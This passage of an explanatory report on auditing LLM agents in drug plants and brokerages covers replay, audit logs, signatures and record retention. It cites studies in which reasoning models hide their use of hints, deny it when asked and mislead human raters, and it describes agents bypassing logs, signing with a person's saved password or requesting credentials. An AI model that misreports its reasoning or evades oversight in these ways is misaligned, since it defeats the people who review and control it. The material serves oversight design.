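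An agent's summary of its own work doesn't qualify as a record of what it did. An agent might finish with the message "I corrected a typing error in the temperature field." The model wrote this afterwards from whatever text it still had, and nothing guarantees that it matches the tool calls. The firm should keep the message because it is part of the agent's output and someone may have relied on it, but it is evidence only of what the agent reported. If a reviewer reads the summary instead of the changes, the firm should record that too.

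### Replaying a run

Investigators can learn what happened from a complete trace without relying on the model. They often want to replay the run as well, which they can do in two ways.

The first is to feed the model's saved outputs back into the host program in a test environment. The program then makes the same tool calls in the same order, provided that the test tools return the saved results. The software accompanying *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026), a study of agents that check the identity of credit applicants, can do this without a connection to the model. This kind of replay is a good way to test a repair to a gate. The plant could feed in the request to enter 4.8 °C and confirm that the new gate refuses it. But the replay can't show what the model would do next time, because the model isn't run.

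The second way is to send the saved input to the model again. This is a new experiment, since the output can vary from run to run, and it becomes impossible once the supplier withdraws that version of the model. Repeating it is useful because it shows how often the model makes the same mistake. If the plant reruns the model 50 times from the point just before the change, and it enters 4.8 °C in 31 of them, the mistake was not a rare accident and other reports may contain it.

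The plant can then remove the operator's note and run the model another 50 times. If the model never enters 4.8 °C, the note almost certainly led to the change. A firm without access to a model's internal workings is unlikely to get better evidence of cause, but this test doesn't show why the model gave the note more weight than the figure already in the report.

### Whether to believe an agent's reasons

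Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Saving this text explains an action only to the extent that the text reflects what determined the model's answer, and researchers have tested how far it does.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint about the answer and then with one. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option, and another put the answer in data attached to the question. They looked at cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The rates were lower, 20% and 29%, for hints that a model arguably shouldn't have used, such as an answer obtained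 without authorisation.

Claude's reasoning was also longer, on average, when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it, so detail in an explanation is not a sign that it is faithful. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks where a planted hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to use the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six types of task they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

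In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models ordinary questions, without hints, about whether one thing was larger, older or later than another, then separately asked the reverse. Answering "yes" to both is a contradiction, but the models often supported both answers with plausible arguments. The researchers found such unfaithful patterns in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on.

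The same Claude model did almost perfectly on this test and badly on Chen's. Arcuschin's test detects a problem only when a model's answers contradict each other, whereas Chen's detects an influence that the reasoning leaves out. Chen's test is closer to the deviation agent's problem, because the agent's reports can be coherent and still depend on a note it should have ignored.

Asking the agent afterwards doesn't solve the problem. William Walden extended Chen's experiment in *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026) by asking models directly about unusual material in their prompts, including hints. The models denied using the hints, even when the instructions said they could use them, and even though their answers showed that they had.

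Suppliers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, and newer ones may do better or worse. A firm can run a similar test on its own agent. For example, it could put a wrong temperature in the operator's note in each of 100 old deviation reports, then count how often the agent adopts the wrong figure and how many of its stated reasons mention the note.

These results create a problem for the "reason" field that Annex 11 requires. The draft revision makes checking the reason for each change central to audit-trail review. This works for people because a missing or strange reason is a warning sign, but a language model nearly always produces a reason that sounds right. The plant should make the agent cite something that software can check, such as "equipment log, 02:10 reading". A gate can look up that line and refuse the change if the figures differ. The free-text reason can stay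 in the record as a lead for investigators, who can test it by rerunning the model without the document the reason cites.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent could alter a log it has access to, perhaps while only trying to free up disk space, so the log needs the same protection as the gates' settings and the kill switch. The host program, the gate and the database should each write their own entries, under logins the agent can't use, to storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits. The draft Annex 11 has a similar rule for people, under which only an administrator with no role in GMP work may change the audit trail's settings or the system clock, and any such change must create an entry. Running an agent under an administrator's login would defeat this separation of roles.

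The recorder should log each tool call before it runs and the result afterwards. Guda and colleagues do this so that if a crash interrupts a call, the log contains the call but no result. Staff then know to check whether the change went through.

Even a well-protected log has an administrator who could alter it, and chained hashes make this easier to detect. A hash is a short code that a standard formula computes from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same hash. In a chained log, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry's text together with the hash of the entry before:

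hash of entry *n* = H(text of entry *n* + hash of entry *n* − 1)

Suppose the temperature change is entry 57 in a log of 200, and someone later edits the old value from 8.4 to 4.9 to make the change look trivial. The hash of entry 57 no longer matches its text. If the editor replaces that hash, entry 58 fails to match, because its hash depended on entry 57's original hash. To hide the edit, the editor must recompute every hash from entry 57 to entry 200.

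A computer can recalculate the hashes in a fraction of a second, so a chain stored in one place gives little protection against someone who can rewrite the whole file. The firm also has to send the latest hash regularly to someone that person can't influence, such as an outside auditor. If it does this every hour, only the entries added since the last hash was sent can be secretly rewritten. Without the outside copy, someone could also delete the newest entries and leave a shorter but valid chain.

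A chain of hashes shows only that the log hasn't changed since the software wrote it. It can't reveal an event that was never logged. If the agent runs a script that writes directly to the database, bypassing the host program, the log will omit the change, but the chain will still be intact. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because an unrecorded event leaves no gap in the numbers. Hashes also can't reveal an entry that was false from the start, as when the software records "approved by reviewer" whenever the approval screen times out.

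Comparing independent records can catch some of these failures. If the database's audit trail shows 41 changes under the agent's login but the host program's trace contains only 40 tool calls that made changes, one change bypassed the host program. A firm could run this comparison automatically every night.

### An identity-checking system under audit

Guda and colleagues describe how one such set of records worked in practice. They built agents to check the identity of people applying for a US consumer credit product, which banks call "know your customer". One agent coordinated others that verified documents, retrieved credit data and decided whether an applicant needed extra checks. The earlier process, which combined fixed rules and manual work, handled about 100 cases a day and typically took two to three days per case. The agents completed about four in five cases the same day. The rest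 went to human reviewers and took up to a week, so some applicants may have waited longer than before.

The records were especially important because US law requires a lender that refuses credit to give reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered. The firm therefore had to show which facts had determined each outcome, even when several agents had contributed. Guda and colleagues found that they had to record the messages between agents as well as each call to a model, because a single call didn't show how one agent's findings had affected another's decision.

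They drew five rules from the experience:

1. Every action in a case carries the same case number.
2. An agent can use only the tools that its task and role require.
3. Every decision that depends on a company policy uses the version currently approved and in effect.
4. No raw documents or personal data reach the model, only selected fields from which software has removed identifying details.
5. Someone who has only the case number can reconstruct the whole basis of the decision.

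The first rule failed initially. The tools kept logs, but without case numbers, so an auditor starting from a refused application couldn't reliably find the tool calls behind it. The firm had to change every tool to accept a case number and then retest it. After that, its internal auditors could reconstruct the full chain of tool calls from the case number, and the agents' records consistently met the requirements for documenting refusals. A firm still choosing its tools can avoid this rework by requiring a case number from the start.

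The second rule also went badly at first because the agents ran under service accounts with far more access than any single case required. Nobody had misused this access, but reviewers counted it as a failure because no job role justified it and the firm couldn't show that an agent was unable to exceed its task.

The most serious failure concerned the third rule. The compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but a person had to approve the new policy before it entered the agents' document store. Until then, the agents kept applying the old policy and put customers through checks they no longer needed. Internal auditors discovered this, not the system's own monitoring. The paper inconsistently describes the approval step as both the cause of the delay and a remedy that the firm introduced afterwards.

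This failure shows the limits of a complete record. Guda and colleagues prove that a program can decide, from the case number alone, whether a case followed all five rules. The proof assumes that every action passed through the gates, that the log is complete and unaltered, and that each policy's approval status is correct. The document store still listed the old policy as approved, so a case that used it would probably have passed, even though the record would have shown which outdated policy the agent applied. Guda and colleagues suggest treating a new version awaiting approval as a warning about the old one, and sending the affected cases to a person.

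The fourth rule reduced the risk of prompt injection, since the model never saw whole documents, but a malicious value in one of the selected fields could still reach it. The records offer a partial check, because an auditor can compare the factors behind a decision with those the policy calls for, and a mismatch may reveal an attack. This comparison would not detect an attack that produces an outcome consistent with the policy. Another drawback of the rule was that a person had to handle cases that depended on information outside the selected fields.

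Another problem was that about one in nine applicants couldn't use the system, because it required both a working phone number and a working email address. These applicants never became cases, so an auditor who examined every case in the log would have found no trace of them.

The study is useful mainly as a list of things that go wrong. It covers one deployment and was written by the people who built the system, and the audit records are confidential. Guda and colleagues don't say how many cases the auditors examined or how often the reconstruction failed. Their published software implements the five rules, but it runs on invented data, so its tests can't confirm how the real system performed.

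Their design also records hashes of each tool's inputs and outputs instead of the material itself. This helps keep personal data out of the log, but a hash can only confirm that a document is the one the agent used. If the firm no longer has the document, the hash can't recover it.

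## Attributing actions and signing for them

An audit trail can show that the login "deviation-agent-02" changed a temperature at 14:32, but an agent can't answer an inspector's questions or take responsibility for a batch of medicine. Drug rules therefore require a person's signature on important records, and European trading rules require firms to identify the person or algorithm behind each trade. A firm that uses an LLM agent has to decide who signs for the agent's work and what that person must check first.

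### What a signature means under Part 11

The FDA defines an electronic signature as a set of symbols that an individual executes, adopts or authorises as the legally binding equivalent of a handwritten signature. Part 11 has four main rules about using one:

- Each signature belongs to one individual, and the firm can't reassign it. The firm must verify the person's identity before issuing it (§11.100).
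- The signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship (§11.50).
- The signature must be bound to its record, so that nobody can cut it out or copy it to another record "by ordinary means" (§11.70).
- A signature that doesn't use biometrics needs at least two components, such as an identification code and a password. The firm's controls must ensure that nobody could use another person's signature without the help of at least one more person (§11.200).

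Section 11.10(j) also requires written policies that hold individuals accountable for what they do under their signatures.

An agent can't sign under these rules. Part 11 doesn't explicitly require an individual to be human, but an agent has no handwritten signature for the electronic one to replace, and a firm can't hold it accountable. An agent's software can attach a cryptographic code to a record to prove which login produced it. The code is useful evidence, but the plant shouldn't accept it as a signature where a GMP rule requires one.

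The stated meaning of a signature matters more when an agent has written the text. If a quality associate asks the deviation agent for a report and then reads it, the audit trail should name the agent as the drafter, and the associate should sign for "review" rather than authorship.

Agents also make it harder to keep a signature attached to the right text. If the agent tidies the wording a minute after the associate signs, the signature appears under a version that nobody reviewed. The software should either lock the signed version or cancel the signature when anything changes.

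### When an agent works under a person's login

The quickest way to give an agent access to a firm's systems is to let it use an employee's login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US standards agency, calls this common and warns against it. An agent with an employee's login can impersonate the employee. This undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action so that the person can't credibly deny it.

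Suppose the associate signs report 1182 at 14:51 with an identification code and a password. When someone signs several records in one continuous session, Part 11 allows each signature after the first to use a single component, provided that only the signer can use that component. But the associate's browser has saved the password, and the deviation agent works in the same browser. The agent could approve four more reports by 15:00. Each would show the associate's name, the correct time and the word "approval", although the associate never saw the report. Once the plant discovered this, it would also have to question the signatures the associate made personally that day.

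The FDA objected to shared logins before LLM agents existed. In its draft guidance *Data Integrity and Compliance With CGMP* (finalized in December 2018), the agency explained that if employees share credentials, "a unique individual cannot be identified through the login", so the system breaks GMP requirements (quoted in ProPharma Group, 2016). The same reasoning applies when an agent shares a login with other users.

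A plant can prevent the problem by giving the agent its own login that has no permission to sign. It should also require people to sign on a screen that the agent can't operate, with a password or fingerprint that the software requests for every signature.

Staff may still hand over their passwords if the agent asks. The Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature lets an agent request more information from its user during a task. NIST points out that an agent could use it to request credentials, which the protocol's documentation warns against. The host program can block any request that mentions a password, but staff also need to know to refuse such requests.

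### Identifying the algorithm behind a trade

Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590 sets out what investment firms must report about each transaction. One field identifies the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision, and another identifies the one responsible for execution. Firms identify a person by a national identifier, such as a passport number, and an algorithm by a code the firm assigns. Each set of program code or trading strategy needs its own identifier, which the firm must use consistently and never reassign.

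A firm might run the example trading agent for clients who have authorised the firm to manage their accounts. The agent decides to sell 60 shares, and a separate program chooses the trading venue. In its report of the trade, the firm gives the agent's identifier for the decision and the other program's for execution. If a trader approves each order, the firm needs a rule for whether to report the trader or the agent as the decision-maker. Naming the trader would be hard to justify if the trader approves 200 orders an hour and never changes one.

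The decision field covers only decisions made within the firm. When a retail customer connects an outside agent, the customer appears in the report as the client, and the agent doesn't appear. After a crash like the ones Wang and Saxena simulated, a regulator could not tell from these reports how many of the sales came from customers' agents.

The scheme also assumes that an algorithm changes only when someone changes its program code, but an LLM agent also changes when its model, prompt or tools do. In one year, a firm might leave its host program alone while the supplier replaces the model once and staff edit the prompt 40 times and add two tools. Those 43 changes would produce 44 versions of the agent. If all the versions shared one identifier, the reports couldn't show which version placed a bad order, but if each had its own, a regulator would struggle to see that they all belong to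 one strategy.

It would be more practical to keep one identifier for as long as the agent has the same trading objective, and a separate register of the model version, prompt, tools and gate settings in use at any moment. An investigator could then use the identifier and time in the report to look up the exact configuration. However, the regulator would have to ask the firm for the register, and it would be wrong if the supplier had changed the model without telling anyone.

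### Giving an agent its own identity

A separate login shows which agent acted, but the firm also needs to record whose authority the agent was using. Much of the technology for this already exists. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, lets a person give one program limited access to another without handing over a password. A 2020 extension called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange has fields for both the person who delegates authority and the program that acts. At the drug plant, it could work like this:

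1. The associate logs in and asks the deviation agent to correct report 1182.
2. An authorisation server issues the agent a token, a digital pass that names the associate as the source of the authority and "deviation-agent-02" as the actor. The token allows changes to the draft of report 1182 for 15 minutes and does not allow approval.
3. The database checks the token at every request and writes both names in the audit trail.
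4. If the agent starts a sub-agent to search old reports, the sub-agent gets its own token, which allows it only to read.

Many tokens work for anyone who holds them, so a thief who copies one from a log can use it until it expires. NIST notes that a further extension can tie a token to a secret key that the agent holds.

A token proves that the associate let the agent edit the report, but not that the associate wanted a particular edit. When the agent changed 8.4 °C to 4.8 °C, its token would have been valid and the audit trail would have recorded the right person, but the figure would still have been wrong.

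NIST began a project on these questions in February 2026. In the draft paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed to demonstrate how firms can identify agents, delegate authority to them and link their actions to a human's authorisation. The draft consists mostly of questions, including how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. The project covers agents inside a company but not external agents from untrusted sources, so it won't help a retail broker whose customers connect their own agents.

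The paper drew more than 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) still described the demonstration as planned in November. NIST had meanwhile published a blog post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

Standards bodies are also at an early stage. *Architecture for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, which sets internet standards, would link every agent to a responsible human but defines no protocol that software could implement. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 white paper from the OpenID Foundation, South discusses two harder cases that also remain open: agents that act for several users at once and agents that delegate to further agents. Forkast reported in mid-2026 that nobody had ratified a standard for agent identity.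 Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that several groups at the IETF's San Francisco meeting were still discussing how to identify agents.

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Part 11 on electronic signatures | Binding in the US |
| Regulation 2017/590 on identifying people and algorithms | Binding in the EU |
| OAuth 2.0 and its token exchange extension | Published standards, voluntary |
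| Guidelines on protecting access tokens, from NIST (2026) | Final since September, voluntary for private firms |
| Agent identity project of Booth and colleagues | Draft concept paper; demonstration planned |
| IETF architecture for human-anchored identity | Early draft |

A firm can act before the drafts are released. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners already advise treating each agent as a distinct identity with tightly limited privileges, according to Enterprise Security Tech. A security specialist quoted in the article adds that every agent should have a human owner who approves what it can do. The owner is responsible for the agent's access, but someone else may have given the instruction or reviewed the result, so the firm should record each of these people separately.

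### The FDA's warning letter to Purolea

A person who signs for an agent's work has to review it properly. In April 2026, FDA sent a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs a warning letter about unreviewed AI-written documents (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026). The lack of review violated the rule that the quality unit must approve or reject procedures and specifications.

FDA inspectors also found that Purolea had never validated its manufacturing process before selling its products. The owner replied that she hadn't known the law required this because her AI agent never told her. Careful proofreading would not have solved this problem, since every document could have been accurate even though the validation was never done. A reviewer has to know what the rules require without relying on the agent.

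If Purolea resumes production, a human from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent" that the company uses for GMP work. The FDA made this demand of one company but based it on rules that apply to every drug maker. A plant that uses the deviation agent should therefore expect to review every report, because checking a sample would leave some reports uncleared.

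The letter was the fourth from the FDA to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026), and the first with a separate section on its misuse, according to Outsourced Pharma (2026). But the case is extreme, because inspectors also found insects and filth in the plant, and the company had released drugs without testing them for microbes. Purolea had hardly done any review, so the FDA didn't have to decide how thorough a review must be. The letter therefore doesn't establish whether a quick look at each report would be enough at a plant where staff sign 40 AI-written reports a day.

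### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Experts often accept a wrong answer when they believe it came from a capable system. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

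Fluent text can have a similar effect. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a language model's answers were correct. The researchers compared models before and after a common kind of training that rewards answers people approve of. The training did not make the models more accurate, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about long passages and 18 points for computer programs.

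People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

None of these experiments involved client letters or deviation reports, so a firm can't assume that its reviewers will miss the same share of errors. But its reviewers face similar conditions, since most of what they read is correct and all of it is well written. The firm can measure how many errors they catch by planting some, as Drapeau suggests, although a small test gives only a rough answer. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be from about 46% to 88%.

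Frequent requests to approve an agent's steps can become as routine as soft blocks. NIST compares this to a trick in which attackers send someone repeated login requests until the person approves one to make them stop. It mentions "flight plans" as a possible remedy. The employee approves a plan before the agent starts, and the agent asks again only if it needs to depart from it.

The design of the review screen also affects whether reviewers catch mistakes. A reviewer who sees "4.8 °C" in a finished report is likely to accept it. The software could instead show the equipment log first and have the reviewer type in the temperature at 02:10, then compare that figure with the agent's. The reviewer would enter 8.4 and find the mistake without having to suspect the report.

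### Reviewing the letter agent's work

A broker has more freedom than a drug plant to choose which documents to review. FINRA generally requires a supervisor to approve a written message in advance if it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. For letters to fewer clients, a broker can decide how much to review based on risk. The letter agent could exceed the 25-investor limit without anyone noticing, for example by sending nearly the same explanation of a new fee to 30 clients in separate runs. The host program should therefore compare letters across runs and hold any that look like a mass mailing.

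To learn whether a letter is right, a reviewer often has to read the trace, including the client's file and the agent's tool calls. At 15 minutes each, the 200 traces from one day would take 50 hours, which is more than six people's full-time work. A random 5% sample is ten traces and takes 2.5 hours. But if two of the 200 letters are faulty, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

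1 − (190/200 × 189/199) ≈ 9.8%

or about one day in ten. If the reviewer misses 30% of the faults in the traces they read, the chance of finding one falls to about 7%.

Random sampling works better against faults that affect many letters. If a model update makes 20 of the day's 200 letters faulty, a daily sample of ten random traces has about a 66% chance of including one on the first day. If only two letters a day are faulty, the sample will take about ten working days on average to include one, and clients will have received about 20 faulty letters by then.

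The broker could instead spend the same 2.5 hours reading only the letters, at three minutes each, which allows a random sample of 50. That would find more faults than reading ten traces if more than a fifth of the faults are visible in the letter. A misleading promise usually would be, but a reviewer might not notice that the agent had left out a fee.

Another option is to choose traces by risk. The broker might classify 20 letters a day as high-risk because they answer a complaint, discuss a loss, or come from a run in which a gate refused an action. A reviewer would read the traces for eight of these letters and for two of the other 180. If 80% of faulty letters are in the high-risk group, each faulty letter has about a 32% chance of review, and the chance of finding at least one of two faulty letters is about 54%.

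The broker could also let a second language model choose the traces. With the error rates assumed earlier, the model would flag about eight letters a day, which would leave the broker time for two random traces.

| How the reviewer spends the day's time | Hours | Chance of finding at least one of two faulty letters |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 traces | 50 | 100% |
| 10 traces at random | 2.5 | 10% |
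| 50 letters at random, if half of the faults are visible in the letter | 2.5 | 23% |
| 8 high-risk traces and 2 others, if 80% of faults are in the high-risk group | 2.5 | 54% |
| 8 traces flagged by a second model and 2 others, if the model catches 90% of faults | 2.5 | 99% |

These figures assume that the human reviewer recognises every fault. The last two rows also depend on guesses about where the faults are. If the second model catches only half of them, the 99% falls to about 75%. If faults are spread evenly over all letters, choosing letters by risk works no better than choosing them at random. If faults occur only in letters that the broker considers safe, the chance of finding one falls to about 2%, or one day in 45. This could easily happen if, for example, the agent misdescribes a routine account transfer.

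The broker should therefore spend most of the reviewer's time on high-risk and flagged letters but always include some random ones. Tracing random letters rarely catches a fault that same day, but over several months it shows whether the broker has misjudged which letters are risky. Two random letters a day is about 500 a year. If the reviewer finds a fault in five of them, about 1% of the letters that passed the other checks are probably faulty, and more if the reviewer misses some.

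The broker's records also need to show who reviewed what. FINRA requires evidence that identifies the reviewer, the letter and the date, and merely opening a letter doesn't count as a review. If a supervisor reads ten traces, then clicks a button marking all 200 letters "reviewed", 190 of those entries are false. The system should mark only the ten, record whether the supervisor read the trace or just the letter, and leave the rest under the agent's name.

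## Keeping, producing and deleting agent records

Once a broker has recorded and reviewed its letter agent's work, it must decide how long to keep each letter and the trace behind it. The SEC's rules set a minimum period for the letter, but how much of the trace they cover is unsettled. A lawsuit can also require the broker to postpone planned deletions, and data-protection law can require it to delete material it would rather keep.

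### How long firms must keep records

Rule 17a-4, reproduced in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, sets how long US brokers must keep each type of record. The period is usually three or six years, and the record must be easily accessible for the first two. FINRA Rule 4511 adds a default of six years for records that FINRA requires without specifying a period.

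Some retention periods start only when a document goes out of use. A broker must keep each version of its compliance and supervisory manuals until three years after it stops using that version, and the Market Access Rule applies the same period to the written description of a broker's pre-trade controls. If the trading agent's limits are in force from January 2027 to June 2028, the broker must keep their description until June 2031.

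Rule 17a-4 also requires a broker to keep its reports on unusual activity in customer accounts for 18 months, but lets it generate a report again when a regulator asks for it instead. This option suits fixed programs but not LLM agents, because a language model's second version might differ from the one the staff acted on. If a language model wrote the report, the broker should keep the original.

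| Record | Source of the requirement | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Client letters and order tickets | Rule 17a-4 | 3 years |
| Daily record of trades; customer account ledgers | Rule 17a-4 | 6 years |
| Data on orders and transactions in the EU | EU market rules; RTS 6 for high-frequency traders' order records | 5 years |
| Deviation report in the US | FDA's GMP rules | Usually 1 year after the batch expires |
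| Deviation report in the EU | EU GMP guide | 1 year after the batch expires or 5 years after its certification, whichever is later |
| Logs of a high-risk AI system | EU AI Act | 6 months |

A drug plant that sells in both the US and the EU has to keep its records for whichever required period is longer. If it certifies a batch in November 2026 and the batch expires in October 2028, the plant must keep the deviation report until October 2029 under FDA rules and until November 2031 under EU rules. Part 11 requires it to keep the audit trail for as long as the report.

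The AI Act's logging duties are the newest of these requirements and the least demanding. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation that uses the system. Amendments in 2026 postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's high-risk list, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. None of the three example agents appears to be high-risk, though an agent that assessed borrowers' creditworthiness would be. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

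### Unalterable storage or an audit trail

Since the 2022 amendments, a broker can choose between electronic storage that nobody can rewrite or erase and storage that allows changes but keeps an audit trail from which the broker can re-create the original. Either system must automatically verify that it has stored records completely and accurately, and must have a backup or equivalent protection. The broker must be able to give examiners one copy that people can read and another that software can process.

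Unalterable storage is the simpler choice for letters, which don't change after the agent sends them, and it prevents the agent from tampering with them. An audit trail works better for records that staff or agents keep updating, such as a client's profile, but the broker has to show that the history includes every change, no matter which login was used.

Two law firms describe the audit-trail option slightly differently. According to Goodwin's *SEC Revamps Broker-Dealer Recordkeeping Requirements* (2022), the system must be able to re-create "interim iterations" as well as the original. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains that for a daily record of trades, the requirement covers the daily record but not each update during the day. These descriptions are consistent if the requirement starts once the required record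 exists. On that reading, the storage rule covers any change to a letter after the agent sends it, but not the five drafts before it.

Some agent services store the whole conversation on the supplier's servers and give the customer only the latest output. If a required record exists only there, the supplier must file a written undertaking with the SEC to make it available, and the broker remains responsible for the record. A company that sells models to the general public may well refuse to file one. SIFMA, the securities industry's main US trade association, reports in its letter to the SEC, *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker-Dealers* (2025), that some cloud providers already refuse, and asks the SEC to drop the requirement. The rule allows a milder undertaking if the broker can reach its records without the provider's help. A broker can avoid most of the difficulty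 by copying each trace to its own archive as the agent works, but it still needs an undertaking from any outside company that hosts the archive.

### Which parts of a trace are records

Rule 17a-4 doesn't mention traces. The provision most likely to cover them requires a broker to keep the communications it sends and receives "relating to its business as such", along with any approvals and internal memoranda. That provision and the rule on order tickets give mixed results when applied to each part of a trace.

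| Part of the trace | Must a US broker keep it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Final letter | Yes | The broker sent it to a client |
| Supervisor's approval | Yes | The rule covers approvals of communications |
| Tool call that places an order | Yes, at least the details that belong on an order ticket | Order tickets are required records |
| Tool call that looks something up | Probably not | It is neither an order nor a message to anyone |
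| Retrieved document | Depends on the document | A client's email is a communication with or without an agent; a news article probably isn't |
| Draft | Unclear | Nobody outside the firm received it, but sending it to a supervisor for approval may make it an internal communication |
| Prompt | Disputed | It may be a communication or only a command to software |
| Reasoning text | Disputed, with a weaker case for keeping it | It usually goes to no one |

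Deciding whether to keep the final letter is easy. Plyler (2025) notes in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms Use of GenAI* that even a chatbot's replies can count as correspondence or retail communications, which firms must review and keep.

"Prompt" covers several kinds of text, and some more clearly need to be kept than others. When the owner of the $50,000 account tells the broker's trading agent to sell shares in any company that cuts its forecast, a customer is giving a broker trading instructions. The broker should keep that message whatever regulators decide about prompts in general. It may also be evidence that the customer gave the broker discretion over the account, which Rule 17a-4 lists separately. It is less clear that an employee's request to the letter agent must be kept, and less clear still for the text that the host program assembles for each call to the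 model, because no person wrote that text as a message.

### The disagreement over prompts

In *AI Prompts and Responses*, Diamond and Sheridan set out the arguments for and against keeping prompts. The case against is that communication takes place between people, so a prompt is closer to a database search or a spreadsheet formula. Many prompts also have little to do with a broker's "business as such", for example when a compliance officer asks for help drafting an internal procedure. The rule also expressly names internal memoranda, so it arguably leaves out other text that a person writes without expecting a colleague to answer.

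On the other side, prompts and responses look like a conversation, and a prompt goes to an outside company whose staff may be able to read it. FINRA already treats what a chatbot tells investors as the firm's communication. Prompts and responses can also show an examiner how much care went into a decision. If an officer got a faulty procedure from a chatbot and kept only the final text, FINRA couldn't tell what the officer had asked for.

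Relying on the "business as such" argument is risky. The phrase has been in the rule since 1961 without a definition, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*. Diamond and Sheridan report that in February 2026 a federal court in Illinois rejected a broker's claims that the phrase was unconstitutionally vague and that it did not cover some of the firm's text messages. The argument is no help for the letter agent, because its prompts concern clients' fees and complaints.

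*AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (Saurack, 2026) describes the main disagreement as whether a prompt resembles a search query or a message to a colleague. The search comparison is better, but how well it fits depends on how the firm uses its agents. Saurack also reports that the bank BNY has 134 "digital employees" with their own logins, nicknames and human managers. A firm that describes its agents this way will find it harder to argue that instructions to them are only searches.

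Regulators haven't settled whether prompt and output logs are required records. FINRA's advice that monitoring "may include storing prompt and output logs" is a suggestion about supervision, not a record-keeping requirement. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that this advice was much more specific than the previous year's. A year later, FINRA suggested detailed activity logs for agents and warned of their "limited auditability", according to Almazora. Saurack finds that firms are moving towards keeping prompts and outputs, and recommends treating any AI interaction tied to customer information as a record by default.

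The industry group SIFMA, by contrast, asks the SEC in its letter to exclude "any inputs into and outputs from any artificial intelligence platforms or tools" from the communications that brokers must keep, arguing that they aren't communications between people. SIFMA was probably thinking of chatbot sessions and meeting summaries, but the letter agent's finished letters are also outputs of an AI tool. SIFMA's proposed rule text covers messages between a broker's registered staff and its customers. A broker could argue that this doesn't include a letter no employee wrote or read. If that argument succeeded, the broker would have to keep a letter that an employee typed but not an identical one from an agent. Any exclusion should therefore apply only to material that stays inside the firm.

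The SEC may well narrow the rule. Sidley reports that the agency's spring 2026 agenda labels the planned changes to record-keeping "deregulatory". *Advisors, Take Note* (ThinkAdvisor, 2026) gives October as the target for a proposal on communications, though none seems to have appeared by early December. SIFMA counts more than 90 SEC cases and $2.2 billion in penalties over messages that firms failed to keep. Diamond and Sheridan think the present SEC is unlikely to bring similar cases over AI prompts, but warn that a later administration might. A broker that deletes a trace now can't recover it if that happens. If prompts count as records, the broker will have to keep those created in December 2026 until December 2029, almost a year into the next presidential term.

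A broker should also expect examiners to ask for traces that it keeps voluntarily. Under Rule 17a-4, it must promptly produce, on request, the records it is required to keep and any others that the SEC has the power to examine.

### What storage costs

Suppose each of the letter agent's traces takes up 2 MB. At 200 traces a day, the broker stores 400 MB a day, or 100 GB over 250 working days. Three years of traces come to 300 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Cloud storage at two cents per gigabyte a month would cost about $6 a month, or $12 with a full backup. If the traces were ten times as large, storage and backup would cost only about $120 a month.

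Brokers pay for archiving software and for staff to run it, as well as for storage. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Broker Record Rules Amid Fewer Firms* reports the SEC's estimate that an average broker spends about $5,000 a year storing the documents that Rule 17a-4 requires. However, *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026), from the industry group SIFMA, claims that the rules cause "massive over-retention" and "extraordinary costs", based on what SIFMA itself calls small informal surveys.

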